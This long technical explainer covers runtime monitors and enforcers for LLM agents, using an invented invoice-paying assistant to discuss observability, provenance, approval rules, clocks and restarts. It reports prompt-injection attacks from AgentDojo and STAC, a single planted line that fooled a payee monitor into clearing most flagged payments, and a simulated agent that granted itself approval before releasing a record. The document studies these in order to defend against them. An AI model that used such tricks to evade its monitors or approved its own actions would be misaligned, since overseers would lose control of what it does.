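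Smaller changes can also make a threshold unreliable. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) covers eight small models and finds that changing the numerical precision or the randomness setting after calibration can make reliability look substantially better than it is. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), a method calibrated to include the right answer 90% of the time did so only 74% of the time after the model read the same wrong answer from several other agents. An assistant that reads other people's emails all day may face a similar problem.

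Regular recalibration can help. In *Green SARC* (2026), which concerns predicting the cost of an agent's work, a limit calibrated on short conversations was too cautious on long ones, covering 98.8% of cases instead of the intended 90%. Continuous updating brought coverage back to 90.0%. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) gives a procedure that maintains a single limit on false alarms while the model, data and threshold all change, but it was tested on document-retrieval systems, not agents.

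Recalibration requires knowing how recent runs turned out, and interventions make some of those outcomes impossible to observe. When the manager sends a receipt after an alert, nobody finds out whether the assistant would have sent it.

### When a rough estimate is good enough

A prediction too weak to justify blocking an action may still help decide when to ask a person. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* suggests combining a strict shield against harms that designers can specify in advance with uncertainty estimates that trigger milder responses, but it found little research on this combination. DreamGuard has separate thresholds for holding an action and for blocking it.

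The accuracy needed depends on what is at stake. An alert is worthwhile when the risk multiplied by the cost of the harm exceeds the cost of the interruption. If an alert takes two euros' worth of the manager's time and a late receipt costs the company ten euros in follow-up work, the manager should get an alert when the risk is above 20%. The chain's estimates were 6% and 30%, so even if both were wrong by 10 percentage points, the company would lose nothing by following them.

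By the same calculation, asking about a payment of 1,800 euros is worthwhile whenever the risk of fraud is above about 0.1%. An estimate that could be wrong by 10 percentage points can't show whether a payment exceeds that threshold. The company is better off requiring approval for every payment, as rule A does, and using predictions where mistakes cost little, as with receipts. Ferrando proposes that a monitor discard its predictions when they become unreliable and return to ordinary rule checking, which is possible only if the strict rules never depended on the predictions.

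## What must a monitor be able to see?

The monitor for rule A permits a payment if its table holds a matching approval, so its verdicts depend on which events reach the table. If the manager approves an invoice by phone, the table has no entry for it. If the log records approvals without the supplier's name, the monitor can't match them to payments. In both cases the verdict is wrong even though the formula and the monitor are correct.

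### Two invoices and one approval

Suppose Acme and Birch have each sent an invoice for 900 euros, and the log leaves out the suppliers' names. The manager approves Acme's invoice. The assistant obeys rule A if it then pays Acme and breaks it if it pays Birch, but the log reads "approve 900, pay 900" either way. The monitor has to give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

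Ferrando states the general condition. Let τ be a history of events, obs(τ) the part of it that reaches the monitor, and b(τ) the right answer for that history. A monitor that always gives the right answer can exist if and only if, for every two histories τ and τ′ that could occur:

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) → b(τ) = b(τ′)

A monitor's answer depends only on its view of the history, obs(τ), so it gives the same answer for any two histories with the same view. If its answers are always right, those two histories must have the same right answer. Conversely, suppose any two histories with the same view have the same right answer. For each possible view, pick any history that produces it and record the right answer for that history. The resulting list is an exact monitor, because every other history with that view has the same right answer.

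The condition determines whether an exact monitor exists, but not how to build one. It also applies to a language model that reads the same log, because reasoning cannot recover a name missing from the log. A cautious monitor could reject a payment whenever some history with the same view would break the rule. It would never release a forbidden payment, but in the example it would also block the payment to Acme.

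Ferrando tested the condition on an agent that handles security incidents. A report to an outside party needed an approval for the same incident. The agent obtained approvals through one software layer and sent reports through another.

| What the monitor received | Forbidden reports sent (of 6) | Legitimate reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Events from both layers, with the incident's identifier | 0 | 0 |
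| The same events without the identifier | 1 | 0 |
| Only events from the layer that sends reports | 0 | 2 |

In the second row, an approval for one incident allowed the release of a report about another. In the third, the monitor received no approvals, so it blocked everything. Ferrando scripted the requests, so the counts illustrate the condition but don't estimate how often agents encounter it.

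Dropping events can also change how a recency rule works. Suppose a rule requires an approval within the last six events, and an engineer filters out routine lookups to keep the log small. Some expired approvals then fall within the last six logged events and count again. Rule A measures its limit in hours, so it avoids this problem as long as the log keeps the timestamps.

A monitor doesn't need the whole history, though. If a trusted program has already checked that an approval came from the manager, the monitor needs only the result of that check, along with the supplier and the amount. It doesn't need the manager's login details.

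### A missing fact and a false one

Most monitors treat a fact that is absent from the trace as false. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) shows how this can cause errors, using the example of a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. One rule forbids the rover to abandon its mission when there is no gamma radiation. If the radiation sensor fails and the rover turns back, the trace contains a retreat but no radiation, so an ordinary monitor reports a violation even though the rover may have been right to leave.

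They address this by replacing each basic statement with two, one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false". If an event contains neither, the monitor treats the fact as unknown. Under rule A, the assistant should hold the payment whether the manager refused it or the approval log was down for an hour. The distinction still matters to the company, which has to repair a broken log but can treat a refusal as final.

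### Where a monitor can block and where it can only watch

Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, connects different kinds of monitor to the same agent. Small programs called adapters turn the agent's activity into events with a common format. The system then selects the fields each monitor may read and converts them into the inputs that monitor takes. A temporal monitor might receive a few true-or-false values, while a monitor that checks the wording of reports receives their text. The system translates each verdict into "permit", "reject", "inconclusive" or "error", and a decision manager combines the verdicts and chooses a response.

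The decision manager's options depend on where the event came from. AgenticRV has adapters for LangGraph, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and Agent2Agent (A2A). MCP is a common way to connect agents to tools, and A2A is a protocol agents use to delegate work to each other.

| Adapter | Can hold and block | Can only watch |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Calls to guarded tools, the start of a workflow, explicit changes to its state | The model's output, steps inside the workflow, saved checkpoints, errors |
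| MCP | Tool calls and requests to read data | Results, errors, cancellations |
| A2A | Outgoing messages and requests to another agent | The other agent's status updates and results |

The middle column applies only when the company has routed the action through the adapter and set the adapter to hold it. An adapter may report a tool call before it happens but be unable to stop it. The accounts assistant's payments belong in the middle column, and the bank's notice of an automatic debit belongs in the last.

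Much of the work is specific to each application. In the incident example, a programmer had to choose 17 fields for the temporal monitor, exclude four that contained raw text, and write code to turn tool calls into true-or-false values. AgenticRV can check that such a configuration is complete, but a person has to check that the chosen fields satisfy the observation condition for each rule, and check again whenever the filtering changes.

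### Five general rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues examined whether the records researchers already collect contain enough information to check temporal rules. They converted published recordings of agents' tool calls into event logs and checked the logs with MonPoly, without running any agents.

Two of the collections contain attacks. AgentDojo tests whether instructions planted in emails, web pages and other data can divert an agent from its user's task. Kekatos and colleagues used its recordings of GPT-4o, with 1,931 successful attacks and 123 runs without an attack. STAC contains 483 sequences of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful step.

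The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. A program sorted the tools into these kinds by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in their names.

At least one rule flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC sequences. In the AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call in 52% of cases and at that call in 18%, so an enforcer that held the flagged call would have had a chance to act. But the rules also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97% of the attacks and 79% of the harmless runs.

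The false alarms occur because the recordings lack information the rules need. The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so a rule that requires approval before a risky action flags every risky action. A list of forbidden words would have given the same verdicts. Legitimate bookkeeping tasks and attacks both move money, and the recordings contain nothing else that these rules could use to distinguish them. The recordings also lack timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues could test time limits only on logs they wrote themselves.

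Sorting tools by name also caused errors. The program originally treated any tool whose name contained "ack", short for "acknowledge", as an approval. "Slack", a workplace chat service, contains the same letters, so inviting a user to Slack counted as permission for every later action in the run. The program also counted read-only tools that list past transactions as moving money. Correcting these errors raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and cut false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%.

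Even the corrected program's labels exactly matched a person's for only 47 of 54 tools. With other reasonable ways of sorting the tools, detection ranged from 69% to 80% and false alarms from 26% to 44%. The formula and the monitor stayed the same, so the whole difference came from how the events were interpreted.

### Where an account number came from

The recordings do contain one useful kind of history, provenance, which is the recorded origin of a piece of data. For example, two banking runs contain the same three tool calls: read the inbox, list past transactions and send money. In the first, the agent pays a supplier who appears among the past transactions. In the second, it pays an account number that appears only in the text of an email. The payment calls look equally normal, but the account numbers have different provenance.

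Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that uses this difference. In the notation used for rule A, it reads:

G ∀s ∀m ( pay(s, m) → P known(s) )

Here known(s) is true at an event if account data lists s as the sender or recipient of an earlier payment.

| Rule for the banking tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer needs an earlier approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
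| Any transfer must go to a known payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |

The first rule is 1.8 times as likely to raise an alarm in an attack as in a harmless run, and the payee rule is 2.9 times as likely. There were only 25 harmless runs, so the drop in false alarms is a difference of only five runs. In 700 harmless banking runs recorded from many models, the payee rule removed 75 alarms. It couldn't have added any, because it flags only some of the transfers that the first rule flags. A similar rule for email, which checks whether the recipient appeared in the user's directory, reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% but also reduced detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

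A company could tolerate many of the remaining alarms. For example, the payee rule would flag the accounts assistant's first payment to any new supplier, which is a sensible time to ask the manager.

### Text that poses as a record

The payee rule had a serious weakness because the monitor identified known payees from the trace, which included text written by outsiders. Planted text had to fool only the monitor, not the agent's model. When the researchers added a single line of it to the flagged runs, the monitor treated the line as account data and cleared 94% of the flagged payments. For the email rule, the figure was 99%.

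The fix was to trust an account number only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had made. A planted message doesn't come from a lookup, even if it looks like a database entry. With this change, none of the planted messages worked, and the monitor flagged exactly as many attacks and harmless runs as before. Because the two versions of the rule give identical results on untampered records, a company that tested them only on ordinary invoices would have no reason to prefer the safe one.

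The repair doesn't help if an attacker can alter the supplier database or forge a lookup. Kekatos and colleagues propose three further requirements that the recordings were too sparse to test: a trusted payee must have been on file before the session began, an approval must name the exact payee and amount, and a new payee must be explicitly confirmed. The first requirement is weaker for an always-on agent, which may start a new session for every run. A false supplier record added on Monday would then already be on file when Tuesday's session begins.

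Other systems track the source of every value the agent handles, not only of payees. In CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, one language model writes a plan from the user's request, and a second model with no access to tools extracts facts from untrusted text. The program that carries out the plan labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds four levels of trust, from highest to lowest: fixed values in the plan, values from the user, results from outside tools, and anything the second model extracted. A value calculated from several others takes the level of the least trusted one.

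One of their sample rules forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from a tainted source. The accounts assistant could meet the recipient condition by taking account numbers from the supplier database, if the company classes the database as trusted. But the amount of an invoice always comes from the supplier's email, so the rule would still block every invoice payment. The company would have to let the manager's approval raise the trust level of the amount for that payment only.

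An always-on agent also has to keep these labels when it saves a note. Otherwise a later session has no record that the printer's seven-day payment terms came from an unverified email, so a provenance rule can't be applied to them.

### An approval needs a moment when someone can answer

Kekatos and colleagues next checked whether approvals were absent from the recordings or their program had missed them. They searched the users' messages as well as the tool names, and added τ-bench, the collection of customer-service tasks, as a comparison.

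| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages per run, on average | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with an approval before the action that needed it | 0 of 6,899 | 3 of 483 | 1,039 of 1,980 |

In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, which gives the task. The user therefore can't approve a proposed action, and better record-keeping wouldn't have found any approvals. STAC has several user messages per run, and up to 70 of its sequences contain some language of approval. But the approval almost always comes too late or concerns something else, because the attacks work by adding the harmful step without consulting the user.

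The policy in τ-bench requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything, and the customer is there to reply. In 52.5% of its runs, a phrase that matches an approval comes before the change. These phrases all answer an agent message with no tool call, so they look like replies to a proposal, but they don't prove that the customer agreed to the exact change.

So a company can't make rule A enforceable just by adding a column for approvals to its log. The agent must also be designed to stop, ask for approval and wait for a reply. Like the agents in AgentDojo, an always-on agent that works through the night gets instructions at the start and then has nobody to answer its questions. The accounts assistant, however, has a tool for requesting approval and can sleep until the manager replies.

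No existing benchmark lets researchers measure how well approval rules catch attacks. AgentDojo and STAC have attacks but few or no usable approvals, and τ-bench has approvals but no attacks. Kekatos and colleagues suggest building a benchmark that includes both attacks and approvals.

### Twelve fields for each event

The researchers also propose twelve fields that a log should record for each event. The right-hand column shows possible entries for the printer's payment.

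| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| timestamp | Monday, 17:21 |
| actor | The accounts assistant |
| tool | The payment tool |
| action | Pay |
| object | The printer's invoice |
| recipient | The printer's bank account |
| source | The database lookup that returned the account number |
| approval_id | The manager's approval at 17:20 |
| session_id | The session that made the payment |
| state_before | 0 euros paid out today |
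| state_after | 1,800 euros paid out today |
| trust_domain | The company's own records |

The harness has all this information when it carries out a tool call, so recording it adds little overhead. The existing collections record the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and recipient. None of them includes timestamps, session identifiers or the state before and after the action.

The list has gaps for an always-on agent. It has no separate field for the amount, which rule A needs, so the company would have to store the amount with the object or work it out from the two states. It also has no link to the causing event, which Louf recommends including.

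The actor field is easy to overlook because the assistant performs most of the actions, but a monitor needs it to check that someone else approved an action. In simulated evacuation missions run by Kekatos and colleagues, the agent could use the tool that grants permission to release a casualty's record. It granted itself permission and then released the record, and the temporal monitor accepted this because an approval came first. The researchers changed the monitor to count an approval only if someone other than the agent had issued it.

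The same audit found three tools that could put a record in a forbidden place without going through the location check. The team had found each one by accident, so they wrote a test that tries to put a record in a forbidden place with every tool that can place one, and requires the monitor to refuse each attempt. The accounts company could run a similar test on every tool that can move money, and repeat it whenever it adds one.

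### Harm in the words themselves

A complete log of tool calls still leaves out the meaning of what the agent writes. Suppose the assistant sends the printer a receipt on time and for the right amount, but the text also includes Acme's bank details. The statement receipt(printer, 1,800) is true, so the monitor marks rule B as obeyed.

Kekatos and colleagues measured this limit on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, so an alarm was only weak evidence that a record was unsafe. Most of the harm consisted of leaked private information, false statements or dangerous advice, which leave no distinctive pattern of tool calls. Better temporal formulas wouldn't help, because the formulas never receive the text.

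One response is to label documents in advance, for instance as confidential, and let ordinary rules use the labels. In the simulated missions, Kekatos and colleagues gave the monitors correct labels but removed the monitor that read text, and three of nine attacks still succeeded. In one, the agent wrote a supposedly anonymous summary that identified the patient. Nobody could have labelled the summary in advance, because it didn't exist until the agent wrote it.

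A second monitor that reads the text can fill part of the gap. Ferrando combined a temporal monitor, which checked approvals and the order of steps, with a program that checked each report's destination and wording. Each alone let two of six forbidden requests through, but together they blocked all six and none of 28 legitimate ones. In one case, the temporal monitor's input wrongly marked a secret report as harmless, and the program found the secret in the text. This case was easy because the program only had to search for one fixed string.

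### Letting a language model label the events

Matching text against a list of fixed strings misses most private information and can't determine whether "fine by me, but hold the second one" approves an invoice. A language model can read such text and decide which basic statements are true, and an ordinary monitor can then check the temporal rule. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents a system called TRAC that works this way. After each step, a model labels what has happened, and a monitor checks the rule by rewriting its formula. *SoK* (2026) describes TemporalGuard, which uses a similar method to check the messages in a conversation against rules about the past.

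Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with language models that read the whole log and judged it directly. The logs came from agents that planned deliveries, cooked or did science experiments in simulation. Small models that only labelled events for TRAC matched or beat much larger models that judged alone. Giving the judges correct labels for every step didn't reliably help them, so their main weakness was reasoning about the order of events rather than recognising them.

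A test with artificial logs supports this. Smaller models got worse at judging even a simple rule when the two relevant events were more than about ten steps apart. Larger models could judge the simple rule across gaps of up to 1,000 steps but became less accurate on a complex one. Models have improved since then, so the exact distances are probably out of date. An always-on assistant may handle hundreds of unrelated events between an approval and the payment that relies on it. A monitor's table works equally well at any distance.

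Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's verdicts of "violated" and "satisfied" are correct if the labels are perfect. In their tests, however, the labels were 98% to 99% accurate in the science setting and only 77% to 79% accurate in the delivery setting, where the largest models did no better than most of the others. If the accounts assistant's monitor labeled 100 emails a day with 99% accuracy, it would mislabel about one a day, and its verdict could then be wrong even though its logic was valid.

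A false approval is more serious than a missed one. If the labelling model misses a real approval, the assistant asks the manager again, but if it finds an approval where there was none, the false entry stays in the monitor's table and can permit a payment at any time in the next 24 hours. An overall accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. The model also reads emails from outsiders, who may word them to get them mislabelled.

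A monitor can show this uncertainty in its verdict. Kekatos and colleagues use four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. Here "presumably" means that the verdict rests on a judgement about text. In the four-valued logic for unfinished traces, the two middle verdicts instead mean that later events could change the result. A company can block definite violations and send presumed ones to a person, or block both. In the simulated missions, blocking both stopped all nine attacks and no legitimate runs, while blocking only definite violations left one attack for a person to catch. Those tests checked text against a fixed list of words, so a paraphrase would get past the check.

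*PL-Guard* (2026) instead has a model estimate how likely each basic statement is to be true, and a logic program combines the estimates. For example, if a message has a 90% chance of being an approval and, independently, an 80% chance of referring to the printer's invoice, the chance that the manager has approved that invoice is 72%. On XSTest, a set of harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, the method complied with fewer unsafe requests than either an unguarded model or a language model acting as judge, but it also refused more harmless prompts. Its decisions depend on comparing an estimate with a threshold, and the quality of that estimate depends on how well the model's probabilities match reality.

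The company can preserve rule A's guarantee by limiting what the model's labels can do. The manager approves payments by pressing a button that records the payee, the amount and the time, and only these records enter the monitor's table. The language model may still read emails and receipts, but its labels can only hold an action or trigger a question, not supply a missing approval. Its errors can cause delays and unnecessary questions, but they can't release a payment the manager hasn't approved.

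Some instructions don't fit this arrangement. "Don't pay the printer until the posters arrive" requires confirmation of delivery before the payment can go out, and the only evidence may be an email saying the posters were delivered. If the model's label were enough to lift the hold, a mistaken or forged email could release the money. The company would need a delivery record from its own staff, or the assistant would have to ask the manager whether the posters have arrived.

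## What does a rule mean when the run never ends?

Suppose the accounts assistant pays Acme at 10:00 on a Wednesday, sends no receipt and sleeps until 09:00 on Thursday. Whether and when a monitor reports a violation of rule B depends on where the trace ends and whether anything updates the monitor while the assistant sleeps.

### The same formula with and without an end

The three-valued monitors of Bauer and colleagues evaluate a finite trace against its possible infinite continuations. ContrAgent and some other agent checkers instead use temporal logic for finite traces. In this logic, F p means that p is true at some point before the trace ends, and G p means that p stays true through the last event.

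The same rule can require different things on infinite and finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F check means that the assistant never stops checking its inbox, which no monitor can confirm or refute. On a finite trace, the formula is true exactly when the last event is a check, so an assistant could satisfy it by checking its inbox once, just before the session closes.

In ContrAgent, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, a payment without a receipt leaves the contract "active" during the session, because the receipt could still follow. When the session ends, the software reminds the agent of every open duty, and any duty that stays open counts as a failure. This suits a customer-service chat, where the work is over once the customer leaves. If the surroundings behave as the contract assumes, only "eventually" rules need this final check, because a broken safety rule shows up during the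 session.

The accounts assistant's runs end whenever it has nothing to do. It paid the printer's invoice at 17:21 on the Monday, then slept until the bank's notice arrived at 17:50. If each run were a session, the check at the end of the first run would report a missing receipt, although the receipt went out 31 minutes after the payment. That report could even cause an error by prompting the assistant to send a receipt before the bank had confirmed the payment. If the harness kept one session open for months, the end-of-session check would never take place.

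### Run, task or lifetime

The company therefore has to decide which events belong to one trace. It could judge each run, each task or the assistant's whole life.

A monitor that judges each run separately ignores what happened before the run as well as what happens after it. Suppose the manager approves an invoice at 17:20 on Monday and the assistant pays it at 09:00 on Tuesday. The approval is less than 16 hours old, but a monitor that starts Tuesday's run with an empty table would block the payment. Judging runs separately suits only rules about what happens within a single run, such as a rule that the assistant must look up a supplier before paying it.

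A task could be everything that concerns one invoice, from its arrival to the receipt, however many runs that takes. This gives the trace a meaningful end but requires an invoice number on every event. In one experiment, Ferrando keeps separate monitor state for each security incident, but leaves it to the application to attach the right identifier. Judging tasks separately misses anything that builds up across them. The three payments that broke rule C belonged to three invoices, each handled correctly. And if the assistant opens two tasks for one invoice, it can pay twice without a fault in either trace.

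Someone must also decide when a task is over. Otherwise, if the assistant abandons an invoice halfway, the task stays open and an "eventually" rule never counts as broken.

Judging the assistant's whole run as one trace captures all of these connections, but that trace never ends. A single unapproved payment in March would still leave the trace in violation in December, and no one could tell from that verdict how the assistant had behaved in the months between.

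| What counts as one trace | A: approval in the last 24 hours | B: receipt within an hour | C: 5,000 euros a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run | Blocks payments approved in an earlier run | Fails if the assistant sleeps before sending the receipt | Misses totals from several runs |
| Each invoice | Works | Works if the monitor has a clock | Misses totals from several invoices |
| The assistant's whole life | Works, but one violation is permanent | Works if the monitor has a clock, but one violation is permanent | Works, but one violation is permanent |

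The company can choose a different trace for each rule. A trace of a single invoice fits rules A and B. A trace of one day of the account fits rule C, with the total starting at zero at midnight and including every payment until the next midnight, whichever run or invoice it belongs to. The rule determines where each trace ends, regardless of when the assistant sleeps.

### Twenty-two hours of silence

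A rule that a receipt must go out "eventually" would never fail here. With the one-hour limit, the violation happens at 11:00 on Wednesday.

A monitor that advances only when an event arrives does nothing at 11:00, because no event arrives then. The next event is the timer at 09:00 on Thursday. Its timestamp shows that the hour has passed, so the monitor reports the violation 22 hours late. MonPoly has this limitation because it postpones its verdict on such a formula until it has read the later events it needs. The verdict is correct, which is good enough for an audit next month, but it comes too late for anyone to send the receipt on Wednesday.

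The simplest fix is for the harness to send the monitor an empty event every minute. The monitor could also calculate when it next needs to run. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) proposes adding to each inconclusive verdict the minimum time before a conclusive one is possible. At 10:00 on Wednesday that time would be one hour, so the harness could set an alarm for 11:00 and leave the monitor idle until then. The paper also considers limits on the number of events before a verdict, but those don't help with a sleeping agent because it produces no events.

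### Acting before the deadline

Even an alarm at exactly 11:00 comes too late for the receipt to be sent on time. An enforcer that can only refuse actions can't prevent the violation, because it happens when time passes, without any action to refuse. But an enforcer that can act itself could send the receipt just before the deadline.

*In the Nick of Time* presents a proactive enforcer that derives the necessary action from the rule itself, so the rule's author doesn't have to write a separate remedy. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, extends the approach to rules with variables, which rule B needs for the supplier and the amount.

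Their method divides events into those the enforcer can cause, those it can suppress and those it can only observe. The enforcer can then intervene on three occasions:

- Before the system takes an action that the enforcer can suppress, the enforcer can block it, and can also order other actions.
- After an event that it could not suppress, it can only order actions in response.
- Before each tick of the clock, it can order actions even if nothing has happened.

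One of their examples is a privacy rule that requires a company to delete a user's data within 30 days of a request. The request arrives on day 10, and the system's next event is on day 50. The enforcer stores a duty to delete the data within 30 days and reduces the time remaining at each tick. It does nothing else until day 40, because the system might still delete the data by itself. On day 40 no time remains, so the enforcer orders the deletion and adds it to the trace. An enforcer that reacted only to events would have waited until day 50.

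The same method works for rule B, with time counted in minutes. The payment to Acme at 10:00 creates a duty to send a receipt within 60 minutes. If the assistant sends the receipt at 10:31, the duty ends and the enforcer never intervenes. Otherwise, the enforcer sends a standard receipt at 11:00, before the clock advances to the next minute.

Hublet and colleagues implemented the method in a tool called WhyEnf and used it to enforce a set of European privacy rules in real time. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, describes a faster successor, EnfGuard, which can handle a maximum of 1,000 to 10,000 events per second. It also supports sums and counts, which rule C needs.

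### What an enforcer can't cause

A rule of the form "whenever A happens, B must happen" is enforceable only if the enforcer can prevent A or cause B. Suppose the company requires the manager to answer every approval request within four hours. The enforcer can't make the manager answer. It could prevent the assistant from asking, which would satisfy the rule but leave the invoices unpaid.

The enforcer also needs a finite deadline. If the rule says only that a receipt must follow eventually, waiting another minute never breaks it, so the enforcer could wait forever. Hublet and colleagues note that an enforcer could set its own deadline, but then whoever wrote the rule might as well have included one.

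Rules that offer a choice can make the enforcer intervene too much. Suppose the rule is "tell the manager about the payment now, or send a receipt eventually". The enforcer cannot verify that a receipt will come, so it tells the manager about every payment that doesn't already have one. This guarantees compliance but changes runs that would have obeyed the rule anyway. Hublet and colleagues prove that an enforcer can avoid unnecessary changes only for safety properties.

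An enforcer could also get caught in a loop. If a rule required it to follow every notice to the manager with another quoting the first, a single notice would lead to infinitely many. EnfGuard checks the form of each rule in advance and rejects rules like this one.

In these systems, "causing" an action means that the software carries out an order, but an LLM agent told to send Acme's receipt may respond with something else. ContrAgent's reminders at the end of a session have the same weakness. To guarantee rule B, the harness has to call the receipt tool itself, using the supplier and amount from the payment record.

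It also has to do so in time. The enforcer must receive events in the order in which they happened, and the interval t between ticks must satisfy:

t > d(system) + 2 × d(message) + d(enforcer)

Here d(system) is the longest time the system needs to report its events and carry out the enforcer's orders, d(message) is the longest delay for a message between the system and the enforcer, and d(enforcer) is the enforcer's longest computing time. If these are 20 seconds, one second and one second, the sum is 23 seconds, and a tick every minute is slow enough. If a language model had to write each receipt and sometimes took two minutes, the condition would fail.

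### An agent that never wakes

The enforcer reads the time from what *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) calls a reference clock. For an always-on agent, this clock has to run outside the agent's process, because that process may shut down while the agent sleeps and the agent's own timer may be the component that failed.

The company can use a separate clock to detect that the assistant has not woken at all. Engineers call this a watchdog timer. It raises an alarm or restarts the system if the system's regular signal doesn't arrive.

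The watchdog's rule is a version of G F check with a deadline:

G (check → F(0,25h] check)

The assistant must check its inbox again within 25 hours of each check. The round bracket excludes the check that started the count, which would otherwise satisfy the rule by itself. If the assistant checks its inbox every day at 09:00 and Thursday's timer fails, the watchdog raises the alarm at 10:00 that day.

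A watchdog could have detected the scheduled jobs that failed to run in Shapira and colleagues' live test. It could start a missed job, alert the manager, or switch to the simple program that sends standard receipts.

A run can start and then fail before the assistant has read anything, so the harness should record "check" only after the inbox has returned its contents. Even then, this record doesn't show that the assistant dealt with the emails correctly. The watchdog can fail too, but running it on a different machine at least prevents one crash from stopping both.

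### Approvals that expire during sleep

Rule A is easier to apply to a sleeping agent because it refers to the past. An approval given at 17:20 on Monday expires at 17:20 on Tuesday, but nothing has to happen at that moment. The monitor needs the correct time only when the assistant next tries to pay.

In the invented logs of Kekatos and colleagues, the same export passes 12 hours after consent and fails after 48. Under a stricter rule, an agent may execute a command only within eight hours of authorisation, so the same command passes after six hours and fails after 40. Elapsed time alone changes the verdict, though the examples don't show how often real agents act on old approvals.

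Counting events instead of hours wouldn't work here. In Ferrando's experiment with security incidents, an approval lasts for six steps, and the count advances with each held request and each completed tool call. The count doesn't advance while an agent sleeps, so an approval given on Friday evening, just before the agent went to sleep, would have as many steps left on Monday morning as when the manager gave it. Ferrando therefore recommends timestamps for limits in real time.

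The timestamps also have to be precise enough to enforce the 24-hour limit. The logs by Kekatos and colleagues use whole hours, and their formula accepts an approval exactly 24 hours old. If the company's log rounded every time down to the hour, an approval from 17:05 on Monday would permit a payment at 17:55 on Tuesday, almost 25 hours later.

If an approval expires while the assistant is inactive, the invoice stays unpaid until the assistant tries to pay, gets a refusal and asks the manager again. A proactive enforcer could request a new approval an hour before the old one expires, although the manager would still have to answer the request.

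### After a blocked attempt

When the harness blocks the unapproved payment of 400 euros to Birch at 11:00, the assistant has attempted a forbidden payment but has not made one. Ferrando argues that a monitor must distinguish attempts from completed effects because the two lead to different verdicts.

A monitor that checks requests reports "violated" from 11:00 on, because blocking the payment doesn't undo the request. A harness that acted on this permanent verdict would block every later payment too, which Ferrando calls fail-stop behaviour. Fail-stop behaviour can be right for a single task the company means to abandon after any violation, but it would shut down an assistant meant to work for years.

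The alternative is a gate that checks only the current request. Let u be the sequence of effects completed so far, x the action the assistant now requests, and L the set of sequences that obey the rule. The gate allows x if and only if u followed by x is in L. The blocked payment never became part of u, so it doesn't affect later decisions. If the manager approves Birch's invoice at noon, the gate will allow the payment at 12:05.

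In Ferrando's implementation, an approval counts only once the approval step has finished, but the gate judges a risky action when the agent requests it, while the harness is still holding it. An approval that the agent has requested but not received therefore permits nothing. In the tests, after the gate refused a report containing a secret, the agent could still send a harmless one, and its earlier approvals remained valid. Ferrando also compared the gate with a separately written checker on all 1,554 possible sequences of up to four events, and the two agreed on every verdict. This rules out many simple mistakes, but not those that appear only in longer histories.

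The company can use both kinds of monitor, with the gate allowing or blocking each payment and the other monitor keeping a permanent record of attempts. If the assistant tries forty times in one night to pay an unknown account, someone should investigate, even though the gate blocked every attempt.

Resetting the monitor after each refusal would erase the day's payment total and any revocations, along with the stored approvals. Losing an approval only causes delay, because the assistant has to ask again, but losing the total is dangerous. Once the assistant had paid out 5,000 euros, one refused payment would set the total back to zero, and the assistant could pay out another 5,000. If the manager had revoked permission to pay Birch because of a dispute, the next refusal of any payment would let the assistant pay Birch again. The assistant could accidentally cause either failure by trying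 again after a refusal.

### What the monitor has to keep for months

The last two rules in the table are additions that the company might want.

| Rule | What the monitor stores | How long | Effect of losing it in a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: recent approval | Approved suppliers and amounts | 24 hours | Blocks valid payments |
| B: receipt within an hour | Payments that still need a receipt | At most one hour | Misses overdue receipts |
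| C: daily limit | The total paid out today | Until midnight | Allows up to 5,000 euros more |
| Never pay an invoice twice | The number of every paid invoice | Forever | Allows a second payment |
| Never pay a blocked supplier | The blocked suppliers | Until the manager unblocks them | Allows the payment |

Time limits keep the storage for rules A, B and C small, but the rule against paying twice needs more storage every year. The company could limit this by sending any invoice more than a year old to the manager. The monitor could then delete invoice numbers a year after payment. However, at four payments per working day, the list grows by only about a thousand entries a year, and an ordinary database could hold a hundred years of entries.

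Losing the stored data is a bigger risk than running out of space. If the monitor keeps it only in memory, a restart makes rule A too strict and the other four too lenient. A company that tested restarts only with rule A would notice some unnecessary refusals and might conclude that the monitor fails safely.

The monitor can save its state in a database or rebuild it after a restart by rereading the event log. Rebuilding requires the last 24 hours of the log for rule A, everything since midnight for rule C, and the whole log for the rule against paying twice (or a saved list plus everything since). Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, can replay recorded events through the same filters without repeating the interventions. Otherwise, a proactive enforcer might send a second receipt for every old payment it reads.

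Deadlines can also pass while the enforcer is down. If it stops at 10:50 and restarts at 11:30, Acme's receipt is already late. The enforcer should still send it and record the violation, so its search for unmet duties has to go back to before the crash, not just cover the last hour.

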